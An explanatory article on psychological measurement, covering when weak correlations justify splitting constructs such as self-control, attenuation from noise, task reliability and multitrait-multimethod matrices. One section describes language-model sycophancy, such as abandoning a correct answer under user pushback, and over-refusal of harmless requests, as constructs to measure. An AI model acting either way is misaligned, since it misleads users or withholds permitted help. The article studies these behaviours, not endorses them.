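# When weak correlations between measures justify splitting a psychological construct

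## What does it mean for a psychological construct to be one thing or several?

A psychological construct is an attribute, such as intelligence, anxiety or self-control, that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from several measures. Psychologists call each measure an indicator of the construct, whether it is a laboratory task or a questionnaire scale. Two indicators of the same construct often correlate weakly, so people who score high on one do not reliably score high on the other. Researchers who find a weak correlation sometimes propose splitting the construct into two or more that they name, measure and study separately. Psychologists have long argued about whether to split impulsivity and the executive functions, the mental processes people use to direct their attention and behavior toward a goal. The same question now arises for sycophancy and refusal in language models,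 the AI systems behind chatbots.

Self-control is a stark example of this disagreement. *Reported Self-control is not Meaningfully Associated with Inhibition-related Executive Function* (Saunders, Milyavskaya and colleagues, 2018) compared two standard ways of measuring it in five samples totaling 2,641 people. Everyone filled in the Self-Control Scale, a questionnaire with items such as "I am good at resisting temptation", and did one of two computer tasks. In the Stroop task, people report the color of a word while ignoring what it says, which is hard when the word "red" appears in blue. In the flanker task, people report which way an arrow points while the arrows on either side point the other way. The score on each task is how much slower people are, or how many more errors they make, when the information conflicts.

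Researchers use both the questionnaire and the tasks to measure a person's ability to override an impulse, so people who report good self-control should slow down less on the conflicting trials. But the pooled correlation between questionnaire scores and slowing was only -.03, where 0 means no relation and -1 means a perfect relation in the expected direction. Either the researchers measured one attribute badly, or they measured two attributes that share a name. Saunders and colleagues lean toward two attributes, but they concede that they cannot tell from their data whether the problem is with a measure or with the construct.

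### Reading a table of correlations

A correlation, written r, runs from -1 to 1 and describes how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line. Its square is the share of the variance in one set that the other accounts for, which is 25% when r is .50 and 1% when r is .10. If the scores jointly follow a bell curve, two measures will put a random pair of people in the same order with probability 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π. That is 67% when r is .50 and 53% when r is .10, compared with 50% by chance.

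Duckworth and Kern (2011), in *A meta-analysis of the convergent validity of self-control measures*, compiled the largest collection of correlations between self-control measures, pooling 282 samples with 33,564 people. They sorted the measures into four types. Executive function tasks include the Stroop task. Delay tasks offer a choice such as $1 today or $2 next week, or ask a child to leave one marshmallow alone to get two later. People fill out self-report questionnaires about themselves, and informant reports come from someone who knows the person well, such as a parent or teacher. The table gives the average correlations between measures of different types and between different measures of the same type.

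| | Executive tasks | Delay tasks | Self-report | Informant report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive tasks | .15 | .11 | .10 | .14 |
| Delay tasks | | .21 | .15 | .21 |
| Self-report | | | .50 | .48 |
| Informant report | | | | .54 |

Convergent validity is evidence that measures of the same construct agree, and discriminant validity is evidence that measures of different constructs can be told apart. The questionnaires in the table converge reasonably well, even when different people fill them in, but the tasks do not. Two executive tasks correlate at .15, about the same as an executive task and a parent's or teacher's report. Such a weak correlation among the executive tasks makes it hard to justify splitting self-control into a "task" kind and a "questionnaire" kind. The delay tasks correlate slightly better, at .21, but that figure rests on only 270 people. For discriminant evidence,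 Duckworth and Kern compared questionnaires about sensation seeking, the attraction to exciting and risky activities, with other self-control questionnaires. Sensation-seeking scales correlated at .48 with each other and at .36 to .40 with the rest, a real but modest difference.

Duckworth and Kern concluded that self-control is a coherent construct with several dimensions. Saunders and colleagues found correlations only a little lower than the corresponding .10 in the table, but concluded that the field had given one name to largely unrelated things. Their conclusions differ so much because Duckworth and Kern were judging a whole table of positive correlations, while Saunders and colleagues were judging one cell of it. *Self report and behavioral measures* also lists weak correlations between questionnaires and tasks for empathy, emotional intelligence and risk preference.

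How much a low correlation means depends on the reliability of the measures, because low reliability pulls an observed correlation toward zero. Reliability is the share of the variance in scores that reflects stable differences between the individuals measured, on a scale from 0 to 1. Researchers can check it by repeating the same test later, giving an equivalent version of the test, or seeing whether the parts of one test agree with each other (Lin, 2027, *From Prompts to Constructs*). By the last of these checks, the questionnaire in the Stroop study had a reliability of .77, and the slowing on the Stroop task had a reliability of only .52. Duckworth and Kern could not correct for low reliability because most of the studies they pooled did not report the information needed.

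Researchers often summarize a table of correlations with a latent factor, an unobserved variable in a statistical model that accounts for the correlations among several indicators. Researchers have to interpret what a factor means, and their interpretation can change. Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, imagine a researcher who builds an intelligence test from seven parts. Vocabulary, arithmetic, general information and finding similarities correlate with one another and yield a strong factor. Reaction time, judging the midpoint of a line and telling two touches on the skin apart are not part of that factor. The researcher concludes that intelligence is skill with words, but has to reconsider after finding that a puzzle with colored blocks, which the examiner explains in mime, also strongly reflects the factor.

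### Constructs in a network of predictions

The idea of a construct that psychologists still use comes from a paper by Cronbach and Meehl. They argued that a construct gets its meaning from the laws in which it occurs. Some of these laws connect it to other constructs, and others connect it, directly or indirectly, to things people can observe. They called the whole system a nomological network, with each construct as a node. On their account, a test measures a construct to the extent that its scores behave as the network predicts.

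Their worked example is an invented test of proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam, at .45 with their fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense they are, and at .68 with an existing anxiety questionnaire. The scores have almost no correlation with social class or career aims, which counts against the rival interpretation that the test measures academic ambition, since ambition should correlate with both. Here the near-zero correlations support the construct, because nothing in the theory implies that proneness to anxiety should be related to class or career aims.

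Cronbach and Meehl saw that when a correlation predicted by the network fails to appear, that failure alone cannot show whether the fault lies in the first test, the second test, or the researcher's formulation of the construct. Even two sound tests can disagree if some other attribute raises scores on one and lowers them on the other. For example, if one arithmetic test rewards speed and another penalizes haste, a cautious child will do worse on the first and better on the second, regardless of arithmetic ability. A researcher has to decide which part of the network to change by asking how much earlier evidence supports each part.

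Splitting the construct is one of the permitted changes, and Cronbach and Meehl give the example of dividing anxiety into types. They thought that a table of correlations often suggests useful places to divide a construct. But they required researchers to test the revised theory on new data, normally before publishing it, because the division may otherwise reflect only the quirks of the first sample. By this standard, a weak correlation is a reason to propose a split, but the evidence for the split must come from new data.

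The network also does not require every pair of indicators to correlate directly. The methods for measuring the temperature of the sun are useless for measuring the temperature of a gas in a laboratory, and vice versa. Physicists still treat both as temperature because the same well-tested theory covers both methods. Psychology seldom has theories of that quality, which is a large part of why psychologists rely so heavily on correlations.

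### Three claims behind "not unitary"

Researchers who call a construct "not unitary" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

The weakest claim is that the indicators do not rank individuals in the same order. Correlations between reliable measures across a large enough group are the right evidence for this claim, and the self-control table is evidence of this kind.

A claim about causes goes further, holding that different mechanisms produce the behaviors. Correlations between individuals are only indirect evidence about this. Shoe size and vocabulary rise together among children because both grow with age, yet no single mechanism produces them. Conversely, suppose that in each of a hundred houses one switch controls two lamps, with bulbs that the owners picked at random. The brightness of one lamp does not predict the brightness of the other across houses, even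 though the same switch turns off both. To establish separate causes, researchers need to intervene or watch the process at work. Cronbach and Meehl cite a researcher who studied how people went about a naval aptitude test and found that it drew on two abilities, spatial visualization and mathematical reasoning. They also cite patients who did worse on a maze test after brain surgery but not on conventional verbal tests.

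The remaining, practical claim is that a single score is useless for prediction or for deciding what to do. An average of a student's marks in French and mathematics may serve a university admissions office well but be no help in choosing a translator. Cronbach and Meehl took a similar view of factors, holding that the best construct is the one that supports the most inferences most directly. Researchers can test the practical claim by, for instance, comparing how well one combined score and two separate scores predict some outcome, or checking whether a treatment changes one behavior but not the other. A measure can be useful in these ways whatever its correlations with other indicators. Saunders and colleagues point out that the Self-Control Scale predicts better psychological adjustment, fewer problems with food and alcohol, and more satisfying relationships, and their finding does not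 change that.

It is easy to move from a claim about how scores correlate to a claim about what causes them. Duckworth and Kern, for example, describe executive function as a collection of distinct processes. That is a claim about causes, although part of the evidence for it is correlations between task scores.

### Jingle and jangle

Psychologists have known for roughly a century about two opposite errors in naming constructs. *Uncovering jingle and jangle fallacies* traces them to Thorndike and Kelley. The jingle fallacy is to assume that measures with the same label measure the same thing, and the jangle fallacy is to assume that measures with different labels measure different things. Wulff and Mata (2025), in *Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle*, illustrate the jingle fallacy with the questionnaire items "I do unexpected things" and "I can never find anything", which both carry the label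 "orderliness" even though a spontaneous person may keep a tidy desk. They illustrate the jangle fallacy with the item "I finish whatever I begin", which can appear under "grit" or "conscientiousness".

There are many opportunities to make both errors. Wulff and Mata report that an American Psychological Association database contains more than 38,000 constructs and 43,000 measures. In the same database, according to *Psychological measures aren't toothbrushes*, 15 different tests are called "job satisfaction scale".

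The study by Saunders and colleagues seems to contain both errors. Participants filled in the Self-Control Scale and questionnaires on grit and conscientiousness, and the three sets of scores correlated with one another at between .60 and .79. So measures with three different names agreed closely, while measures that share the name self-control did not agree at all. Researchers who split self-control to avoid the jingle fallacy could still be committing the jangle fallacy by treating grit as a separate construct.

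The jangle fallacy gets more attention than the jingle fallacy. *Beyond redundancy* attributes this to the standard statistical tools, which are good at finding measures that overlap. Blötner (2025), in *Extending Lawson and Robins' (2021) guideline*, recommends a more demanding check based on the idea of a network. Researchers first predict where two measures' correlations with a range of other variables should match and where they should differ, then compare those correlations. Two measures that deserve one name should have similar relations with other variables, and a low correlation between the two is only one part of that comparison.

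### Sycophancy and refusal

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or defer to the user beyond what accuracy or merit warrants. For example, a user asks which planet is largest, and the model correctly answers Jupiter. When the user replies "Are you sure?", the model apologizes and switches to Saturn.

Researchers also use the word for behavior that looks very different. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) uses three benchmarks, which are standardized sets of test prompts with a scoring rule. One measures how often a model gives up a correct answer under pushback, as in the Jupiter example. Another measures how often it echoes the user's opinions on politics, philosophy and language technology. The third, ELEPHANT, measures how far it goes to protect the user's desired self-image, for instance when the user describes a moral dilemma. *From Preference Data to Personalization*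 (2026) and *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) review other benchmarks, which measure how quickly a model changes its position over a long conversation or whether it accepts a false premise in a mathematical proof.

Sharing the label "sycophancy" does not necessarily mean that measures capture the same thing. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five main approaches to measuring sycophancy and warns that the differing concepts behind them limit comparison between studies. The paper also objects that the "Are you sure?" test does not separate sycophancy from a general lack of robustness, since a model may change its answer because it defers to the user or because its first answer was shaky. It would also be a mistake to assume that different labels always refer to different constructs. One team that Batzner and colleagues cite changed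 its term from "sycophancy" to "agreeableness bias" between two versions of the same paper.

Discriminant validity is no easier to establish. Lin distinguishes sycophancy from acquiescence bias, in which a model agrees with whatever statement it gets, including both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) introduces a questionnaire for rating a chatbot's sycophancy, with an overall score and three facets, and reports a notable link between these ratings and empathy and agreeableness. A high rating might therefore partly reflect warmth. Lin also cautions that evidence for a construct in humans does not carry over to language models. Calling sycophancy a construct here means only that researchers infer a tendency from several measures of a model's behavior, without assuming that the model wants to please anyone.

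A language model refuses when it declines to do what a user asks. A model that declines to explain how to build a pipe bomb is presumably refusing as its developer intended. Over-refusal is declining a harmless request, as when a model won't explain how to kill a frozen computer program, apparently because of the word "kill". Whether these are one tendency or two matters to a developer who wants to reduce over-refusal, because a fix might also weaken refusals of dangerous requests.

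Suppose two benchmarks of sycophancy, or two of refusal, rank the same twenty models differently. This appears to support the claim that the benchmarks measure distinct behaviors on which models rank differently. It doesn't show whether different mechanisms produce those behaviors within any one model, or whether a developer needs two remedies. The weak correlation could also result from measurement noise, effects of the measurement method, or a hierarchy in which the behaviors share a common part but each also has a part of its own.

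## How much can measurement noise weaken a correlation?

Researchers can calculate how much measurement noise should weaken a correlation. The psychologist Charles Spearman published the formula in 1904, starting from the idea that every score is a true score plus an error. A person's true score is the average they would get over endless repetitions of the test. The error is the difference between that average and their score on one occasion, which might come from a lapse of attention or a lucky guess.

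A person's score on one test is X = T + E and on another is Y = U + F, where T and U are the true scores and E and F are the errors. Spearman assumed that the errors are random, and so uncorrelated with the true scores and with each other. The variance of X is then the variance of T plus the variance of E, and the reliability of X is the variance of T divided by the variance of X.

A correlation is the covariance of two sets of scores (how far they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors do not rise and fall together, so the covariance of X and Y equals the covariance of T and U. But the errors do spread the scores out, which makes the standard deviations larger. The standard deviation of T is √(reliability of X) times that of X, and the same holds for U and Y. Putting these into the definition of a correlation gives Spearman's result:

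observed r = true r × √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

If two tests each have a reliability of .50, a true correlation of .80 shrinks to .40, and two tests of exactly the same attribute correlate at only .50. Psychologists call this effect attenuation. In *Estimating correlations across tasks in experimental psychology*, Yang and Rouder (2026) simulated scores for 200 people on two tasks with a true correlation of .70. After they added noise to the scores, the correlation was .41.

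Dividing by the square root gives Spearman's correction, an estimate of the correlation that error-free tests would show:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of X × reliability of Y)

In the Stroop study by Saunders and colleagues, the reliabilities were .77 and .52, and the square root of their product is .63. If that figure held for all five samples, correcting for noise would change the pooled correlation from -.03 to -.05. Noise multiplies the true correlation by this square root, so a strong true correlation can end up this close to zero only if the tests are extremely unreliable.

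### The reliability paradox

The Stroop and flanker effects are among the most dependable in experimental psychology, but the tasks often don't measure differences between people reliably. Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2017) explain why in *The reliability paradox*. Experimenters call an effect reliable if nearly everyone shows it and it replicates consistently, while researchers who study differences between people call a measure reliable if it puts people in the same order each time. Suppose that conflicting information slows everyone by exactly 60 milliseconds. The effect would be ideal for an experiment, but any differences between people's scores would be pure error, so the reliability would be zero.

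The conflict shows in the statistics that the two kinds of researcher use. Experimenters often use a t-test, which divides the average effect by a measure of how much the effect varies between people, so they get a larger t-value when the effect is similar across people. Researchers who repeat a test often use the intraclass correlation, which is the variance between people divided by the sum of that variance, the variance between sessions and the error variance. It falls when people are more alike, even if the error stays the same.

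To measure how large the problem is, Hedge and colleagues had 50 undergraduates in one study and 62 in another do four tasks in a 90-minute session and repeat them in a second session, normally three weeks later. Two were the Stroop and flanker tasks, with 240 trials in each condition. In the go/no-go task, people press a key for three letters but hold back for a fourth. In the stop-signal task, people respond to a shape unless they hear a tone, and the score estimates how long they need to cancel the response. The participants also filled in an impulsivity questionnaire with five scales. The table gives the reliability of each score between sessions.

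| Score | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Stroop: slowing | .60 | .66 |
| Flanker: slowing | .40 | .57 |
| Go/no-go: wrong key presses | .76 | .76 |
| Stop-signal: time to cancel a response | .36 | .49 |
| Impulsivity questionnaire: five scales | .70 to .87 | .73 to .89 |

These figures are rough because the samples were small. For the flanker task in the first study, the 95% confidence interval ran from .12 to .61.

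A score can be unreliable even when its measurement error is small, if people differ little on it. In the first study, the typical error in a person's flanker score was 15 milliseconds, compared with 21 for the Stroop score, but the flanker score was less reliable because people differed less on it. Subtraction partly explains the low reliability. Response times had a reliability of .74 when the arrows agreed and .66 when they conflicted, but the difference between the two had a reliability of only .40. People who are slow on one kind of trial are usually slow on the other, so subtracting removes much of the stable difference between people while keeping the errors from both conditions.

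In a third study, 42 undergraduates saw a large letter made up of small letters and had to name either the large one or the small ones. On average, they were faster with the large letter by a similar amount in both sessions, but the reliability of this advantage was zero.

Hedge and colleagues then applied Spearman's correction to the combined data from the first two studies. The correlation between slowing on the Stroop and flanker tasks rose from .14 to .25. The correlation between go/no-go errors and stop-signal times rose from .52 to .90, high enough that a researcher might treat the two tasks as measures of one ability. But the correction also enlarged correlations that count against a single ability. People who were slowed more by the flanker arrows tended to cancel a response somewhat faster, with a correlation of -.14 before correction and -.31 after. The noise that Spearman's correction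 adjusts for only shrinks correlations toward zero, so it does not explain why a correlation that should be positive comes out negative.

### How many trials does a task need?

*Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize correlations* (Rouder, Kumar and Haaf, 2023) collects twelve published correlations between the Stroop and flanker effects, ranging from -.05 to .23. To find out how far noise could account for such low values, the paper reanalyzes the raw data from 24 tasks, most of them Stroop, flanker or Simon tasks. In a Simon task, people respond to a feature such as color and ignore which side of the screen it appears on.

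Their model separates two kinds of variation. Trial noise, σ, is the standard deviation of one person's response times within one condition. The true spread, σθ, is the standard deviation of the true effect across people. On average over the 24 tasks, conflict slowed people by 59 milliseconds, with a true spread of 27 milliseconds and trial noise of 220. Rouder and colleagues take 25 and 200 milliseconds as typical values, so the ratio γ = σθ/σ is 1/8.

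They also explain why the true spread is so small. Presumably nobody is truly faster when the information conflicts, so everyone's true effect is above zero. If the effects average 60 milliseconds and follow a bell curve with practically nobody below zero, their standard deviation can't be much more than 25 milliseconds.

The ratio determines the attenuation. An average over L trials has an error variance of σ²/L, and the difference between two such averages has an error variance of 2σ²/L. The reliability of the difference is therefore σθ²/(σθ² + 2σ²/L), which simplifies to

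L / (L + 2/γ²)

When two tasks have the same reliability, the square root in Spearman's formula equals that reliability, so the expression for reliability also gives the factor by which noise multiplies their true correlation. With γ = 1/8, 2/γ² is 128. With 100 trials per condition, the factor is 100/(100 + 128), or .44, so a true correlation of .80 appears as about .35. Raising the factor to .90 takes about 1,150 trials per condition, or 2,300 per task. The table shows the factor for the typical ratio, a less favorable one and a more favorable one.

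| Trials per condition | γ = 1/11 | γ = 1/8 | γ = 1/5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | .17 | .28 | .50 |
| 100 | .29 | .44 | .67 |
| 400 | .62 | .76 | .89 |
| 800 | .77 | .86 | .94 |
| 1,150 | .83 | .90 | .96 |

The Stroop task's reliability and its correlation with any other task both depend on how many trials each person does. Two laboratories could use the same tasks on similar people and find different correlations only because one ran more trials.

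In *Attentional control data collection*, Haaf, Hoffstadt and Lesche (2025) extended the analysis to 64 data sets and again found generally low reliability. They advise researchers to consider using at least 400 trials per person in each condition.

Adding people does not remove the effect of measurement noise because, as Yang and Rouder point out, each new person adds one more displaced point to the scatter plot. The observed correlation becomes more precise, but it settles on a value that is too low. With 100 trials per condition and a true correlation of .80, a study of 10,000 people would very probably report a correlation between .33 and .37. Rouder and colleagues warn that using many participants and few trials makes researchers highly confident in a wrong answer.

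The formula also allows a check on the twelve published correlations. Their average is about .10, which becomes .24 when divided by .44. For a true correlation of .80 to appear as .10, a typical study would need to have only about 20 trials per condition, and none of the 24 reanalyzed tasks had fewer than 46. The studies differ in noise and number of trials, so this check is rough, but it suggests that trial noise alone is not hiding a correlation as high as .80 between the Stroop and flanker effects, although it could easily be hiding one of .20 or .30.

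### Why correction is not a cure

If researchers know the size of the attenuation, they can divide the observed correlation by it, but the result can be far from the true correlation. Rouder and colleagues tried this on simulated data with realistic amounts of noise and a true correlation of .80. The corrected values ran from .38 to 1.72, and about 10% of them were above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

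Dividing by a small number magnifies chance errors along with the correlation. With 200 people, an observed correlation of .35 has a standard error of about .06. Dividing by .44 raises the standard error to .14, even if the reliabilities are known exactly. In practice, researchers estimate the reliabilities from the same noisy data, and underestimating them inflates the corrected correlation.

Researchers also have to decide which reliability to use in the correction. In *On the psychometric evaluation of cognitive control tasks*, Snijder, Tang and colleagues (2023) tested 128 people online in two rounds of 15 sessions each. In the standard version of their Stroop task, the reliability of slowing was .82 when they compared one half of the trials with the other (split-half), but .27 when they compared the first round with the second, three weeks later (retest). If two tasks each had these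 reliabilities and correlated at .13, the corrected correlation would be .16 using the split-half figure and .48 using the retest figure. The split-half figure suits questions about how people differ on the day of testing, while the retest figure suits questions about lasting differences, provided that whatever changed between the rounds affected the two tasks independently.

Hierarchical models are a more elaborate way to correct for noise. Researchers fit a single model to everyone's trials instead of first averaging each person's. The model has separate terms for trial noise, the true spread between people and the correlations between true effects on different tasks. It pulls each person's estimated effect toward the group average, more strongly when that person's data are noisier.

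In simulations by Rouder and colleagues with 200 people and 100 trials per condition, such models removed most of the bias. But when the true correlation was .20, their estimates still ranged from -.29 to .58. The typical error was .17, about the same as for Spearman's correction. In a simulation with six tasks, the models' typical error was .19, compared with .59 for Spearman's correction. The models also give a 95% interval for each estimate, and across the simulations with two tasks, these intervals contained the true correlation about 89% of the time.

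Most of these models are Bayesian, so the researcher starts with a prior, which states what values are plausible before seeing the data. Yang and Rouder found that the prior can shift the answer. With one popular prior, expecting too little variation between people makes the estimated correlations too high, and expecting too much makes them too low. Another prior largely avoids this problem but can take orders of magnitude longer to compute. Mehrvarz and Rouder (2023), in *Bayesian hierarchical model approaches for disattenuating correlation in studies of individual differences*, propose a prior under which all the correlations are positive, and report reasonable precision even with unreliable tasks. This prior is useful when there are good grounds to expect positive correlations, but a researcher who wants to know whether two tasks are related at all would be assuming part of the answer.

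Rouder and colleagues also applied their model to data from a 2018 study by Rey-Mermet, Gade and Oberauer, who had concluded that inhibition is not a single ability. People did color and number Stroop tasks and letter and arrow flanker tasks, with just over 90 trials per condition. The 95% interval for the true correlation between the color Stroop and arrow flanker tasks ran from -.27 to .39. People's scores on the arrow flanker task varied so little that trial noise alone could account for the variation, which leaves almost nothing to correlate with another task. Most of the other intervals were also too wide for a firm conclusion, but the model placed the correlation between the two Stroop tasks fairly precisely near zero. Rouder and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the correlations are low because of noise or because the abilities are separate.

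### Longer tests and better tasks

Collecting more trials directly reduces the noise. For *Precise individual measures of inhibitory control* (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Caterina Gratton's team had nine people do four inhibition tasks over 36 sessions, according to the Beckman Institute at the University of Illinois, where the team works. The researchers estimate that a precise score for one person takes about 1,000 trials, or roughly an hour of testing. A flanker test from the US National Institutes of Health uses only 40. The 1,000-trial estimate fits the formula above, which gives a reliability of .80 for that many trials split evenly between two conditions. The team also used simulations and two public data sets, and found that the number of trials per person matters more for reliability than the number of people.

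A sample of nine people can show how long a test has to be, but it is far too small to show whether precise scores on different tasks agree. The study by Snijder and colleagues is more informative about this. It used three versions each of the Stroop task and three other tasks that require people to resist a misleading response. The average correlation between the first and second rounds was .39 with the usual scoring and .85 with a hierarchical model.

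The lower figure describes the scores a researcher would normally use, and the higher one estimates how well people's true effects agree across the two rounds. Trial noise may not explain the whole gap, because the two halves of the Stroop task agreed so well within a round. The model also uses the logarithms of response times, so very slow responses count for less.

Despite the better reliability, the tasks did not correlate with one another. In the first round, the correlations between tasks averaged .03 with the usual scoring and -.01 with the model's estimates, and 33 of the 36 correlations were between -.20 and .20. By contrast, the average correlation between different versions of the same task rose from .32 to .48 with the model. Snijder and colleagues fitted a separate model to each version of each task, so the estimates still contained some noise, but no reasonable correction would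 turn averages this close to zero into a strong correlation.

Other long tests have given similar results. In *How can we achieve a good measurement of attentional control*, Rey-Mermet, Haaf and colleagues review attempts to raise reliability with more trials. Reliability did rise, but most correlations between tasks stayed below .30. The researchers also describe their own 2025 analysis, which combined a hierarchical model with a model of how people trade speed for accuracy. The resulting correlations were fairly precise but still low. This is better evidence against a common ability than the wide intervals in the reanalysis by Rouder and colleagues, though it depends on the speed-accuracy model being right.

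Reliable tests can correlate strongly, weakly or hardly at all. *A measure of reliability convergence to select and optimize cognitive tasks* reports correlations of .52, .35 and .05 for three pairs of scores from a larger set of tests, each score with a reliability of at least .85. The 95% interval for the weakest correlation has an upper limit of .21, which rises only to .25 when corrected using reliabilities of .85. Noise is therefore not a good explanation of that weak correlation.

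Adding trials makes the test longer, and people get tired or bored. With practice, they may also do the task automatically, with little need for control. The calculation of 1,150 trials assumes that people differ as much late in the test as at the start. Kucina, Wells and colleagues (2023), in *Calibration of cognitive tests to address the reliability paradox for decision-conflict tasks*, found that differences between people tended to shrink as trials accumulated, so each extra trial helped less than the formula predicts.

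Kucina and colleagues tried to increase the true spread by making the misleading information harder to ignore. In their flanker task, the arrows were close together and shifted unpredictably to the left or right, so people could not fix their attention on the target in advance. In some versions of the tasks, a third of the trials also required a second response based on the information people had just tried to ignore. This discouraged people from using tricks such as blurring their vision to avoid reading the word in a Stroop task. Another task combined Stroop and Simon conflict by showing a color word on the left or right of the screen.

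An ordinary flanker task needed 614 trials in total to reach a reliability of .81, and the redesigned one needed 72. An ordinary Stroop task needed 520, a Stroop task with second responses needed 199, and the combined task with second responses needed 122. (Kucina and colleagues label this level of reliability .9, but in their formula for counting trials, .9 is the correlation between scores and true scores. *Classical Measurement Errors* shows that reliability is the square of that correlation.) The researchers also presented the tasks as a video game, but versions without the game worked about as well. All these reliabilities come from a single period of testing, and reliability over weeks would probably be lower.

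It is not yet clear whether scores on redesigned tasks correlate with each other. Rey-Mermet and colleagues found only one test of this, a 2025 experiment by Moretti and others that used two tasks. The correlations ranged from .11 to .66, depending on how the experimenters strengthened the conflict and which score they used. The upper end is far above the published correlations between ordinary Stroop and flanker tasks, so poor measurement may explain much of why some pairs of tasks correlate weakly.

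An easier way to get reliable scores is to use only the response times from conflicting trials, without the subtraction. In the first study by Hedge and colleagues, this would have raised the reliability of the flanker score from .40 to .66. But these response times also depend on how quickly a person sees a stimulus and presses a key. Two such scores could correlate well because some people are faster at everything, even if how well people handle conflict in one task is unrelated to how well they handle it in the other.

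## Can the way something is measured make one construct look like several?

Someone who is quick at everything will do well on any timed test, whatever its designers want to measure. Psychologists use the term method variance for differences in scores that come from how researchers measure something rather than what they measure. Raters who give the people they like high marks on everything also create method variance. Unlike random error, method variance is stable across occasions, so it counts toward a test's reliability and Spearman's correction does not remove it.

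Campbell and Fiske (1959) introduced the standard way to look for method variance in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They described every test as a "trait-method unit", a combination of the trait it is meant to measure and a procedure that could also measure other traits. ("Trait" is their word for a construct on which individuals differ.) If two questionnaires about different traits correlate highly, the traits may be similar, or the shared format may be responsible. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need to measure at least two traits, each with at least two methods.

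### The multitrait-multimethod matrix

A multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of correlations in which every trait is measured once by every method. Campbell and Fiske discuss a small one from a 1956 analysis by Mayo. It covers the intelligence and effort of 166 people, with a peer rating and an objective measure for each trait.

| | Peer: intelligence | Peer: effort | Objective: intelligence | Objective: effort |
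|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer: intelligence | (.85) | | | |
| Peer: effort | .66 | (.84) | | |
| Objective: intelligence | .46 | .29 | | |
| Objective: effort | .46 | .40 | .10 | |

There are four kinds of entry. The reliabilities are in parentheses, and Mayo had none for the objective measures. The validity values are correlations between different measures of the same trait, .46 for intelligence and .40 for effort. The heterotrait-monomethod values are correlations between different traits measured by the same method, .66 for the peer ratings and .10 for the objective measures. The heterotrait-heteromethod values, .46 and .29, are correlations between different traits measured by different methods.

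Campbell and Fiske proposed four checks, the first for convergent validity and the other three for discriminant validity. First, the validity values should be clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. Second, each should be higher than the heterotrait-heteromethod values in its row and column, because two tests of one trait should agree better than two tests that share neither trait nor method. Third, each should be higher than the heterotrait-monomethod values, because sharing a trait should matter more than sharing a method. Fourth, the traits should relate to one another in the same pattern under every combination of methods, which researchers can only check with three or more traits.

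Mayo's data pass only the check for convergence. The objective measure of effort correlates at .40 with peer-rated effort but at .46 with peer-rated intelligence, and the two measures of intelligence correlate no more strongly than .46. For both traits, the correlation between the peer rating and the objective measure is well below the .66 between the two peer ratings. Peers who thought well of someone probably rated that person highly on both traits, which psychologists call a halo effect. A researcher with only the peer ratings might have concluded that intelligence and effort largely overlap, while one with only the objective measures would have found them almost unrelated.

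Most of the other matrices that Campbell and Fiske found were worse. Among schoolchildren, peers' ratings of courtesy and honesty correlated at .74, but ratings of courtesy correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The test's reliability was .28, so noise explains part of the disagreement, but correcting for unreliability raises the correlation to only .27. In a study of laboratory animals, hunger and thirst correlated at .87 when measured by activity in a running wheel, about as highly as each wheel measure correlated with itself when repeated. When measured with an obstruction box, hunger and thirst correlated at .54.

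Some traits did pass, including assertiveness. When 124 trainee clinical psychologists were assessed, their ratings of their own assertiveness correlated at .46 with ratings by teammates who had lived with them for six days. In a selection of five distinct traits, this was higher than any correlation between assertiveness and another trait, even when both were measured by the same method. Campbell and Fiske considered these data typical of the best personality ratings available at the time.

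### Two opposite errors

Suppose that each score is the sum of a trait, a method effect and random error, all independent of one another. Let t be the share of the variance that comes from the trait and m the share that comes from the method, and suppose that these shares are the same for every test. Then:

same trait, different methods: r = t

unrelated traits, same method: r = m

reliability of each test = t + m

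If the trait accounts for 20% of the variance in each test's scores (t = .20) and the method accounts for 50% (m = .50), two tests of the same trait correlate at only .20 when their methods differ. Correcting for the tests' reliability of .70 raises this to .29, which is still low enough that a researcher going by the correlations would split the trait. The same researcher would merge two unrelated traits if their tests shared a method, because those tests would correlate at .50.

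What counts as a method depends on what the researcher is studying. Campbell and Fiske point out that a habit of agreeing with every statement is a nuisance to someone measuring anxiety, but it is the trait itself to someone studying agreement. They illustrate this with six tests from a 1936 study by R. L. Thorndike, which covered memory, comprehension and vocabulary, each with social and with abstract content. Researchers can use the same correlations to validate social intelligence, treating memory, comprehension and vocabulary as methods, or to validate those three abilities, treating the two kinds of content as methods.

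### Models that separate traits from methods

Later researchers fitted factor models instead of comparing correlations by eye. In the usual version, each score depends on one latent factor for its trait and another for its method. Trait factors can correlate with one another, and so can method factors. These models often fail because the correlations between scores do not contain enough information to tell the two kinds of factor apart.

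The simple case above shows why. If the traits correlate at φ and the methods at ψ, the matrix contains only three different values apart from the reliabilities:

same trait, different methods: t + mψ

different traits, same method: tφ + m

different traits, different methods: tφ + mψ

The three equations have four unknowns. Knowing the reliability, t + m, doesn't help, because it always equals the first correlation plus the second minus the third. Suppose the three correlations are .40, .50 and .20. They fit perfectly if the traits are unrelated and account for 20% of the variance, while the methods correlate at .40 and account for 50%. They fit just as well if the traits correlate at .50 and account for 40%, while the methods are unrelated and account for 30%.

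In real data, the shares differ from test to test, which gives the model more information, but often only a little more. Many solutions then fit almost equally well. The computer may never settle on one, called a failure to converge, or it may settle on an impossible one, such as one with a negative variance. Researchers can force an answer by adding an assumption, for instance that the methods are unrelated. In the example, that assumption would select the solution in which the traits correlate at .50, without any evidence that it is the right one.

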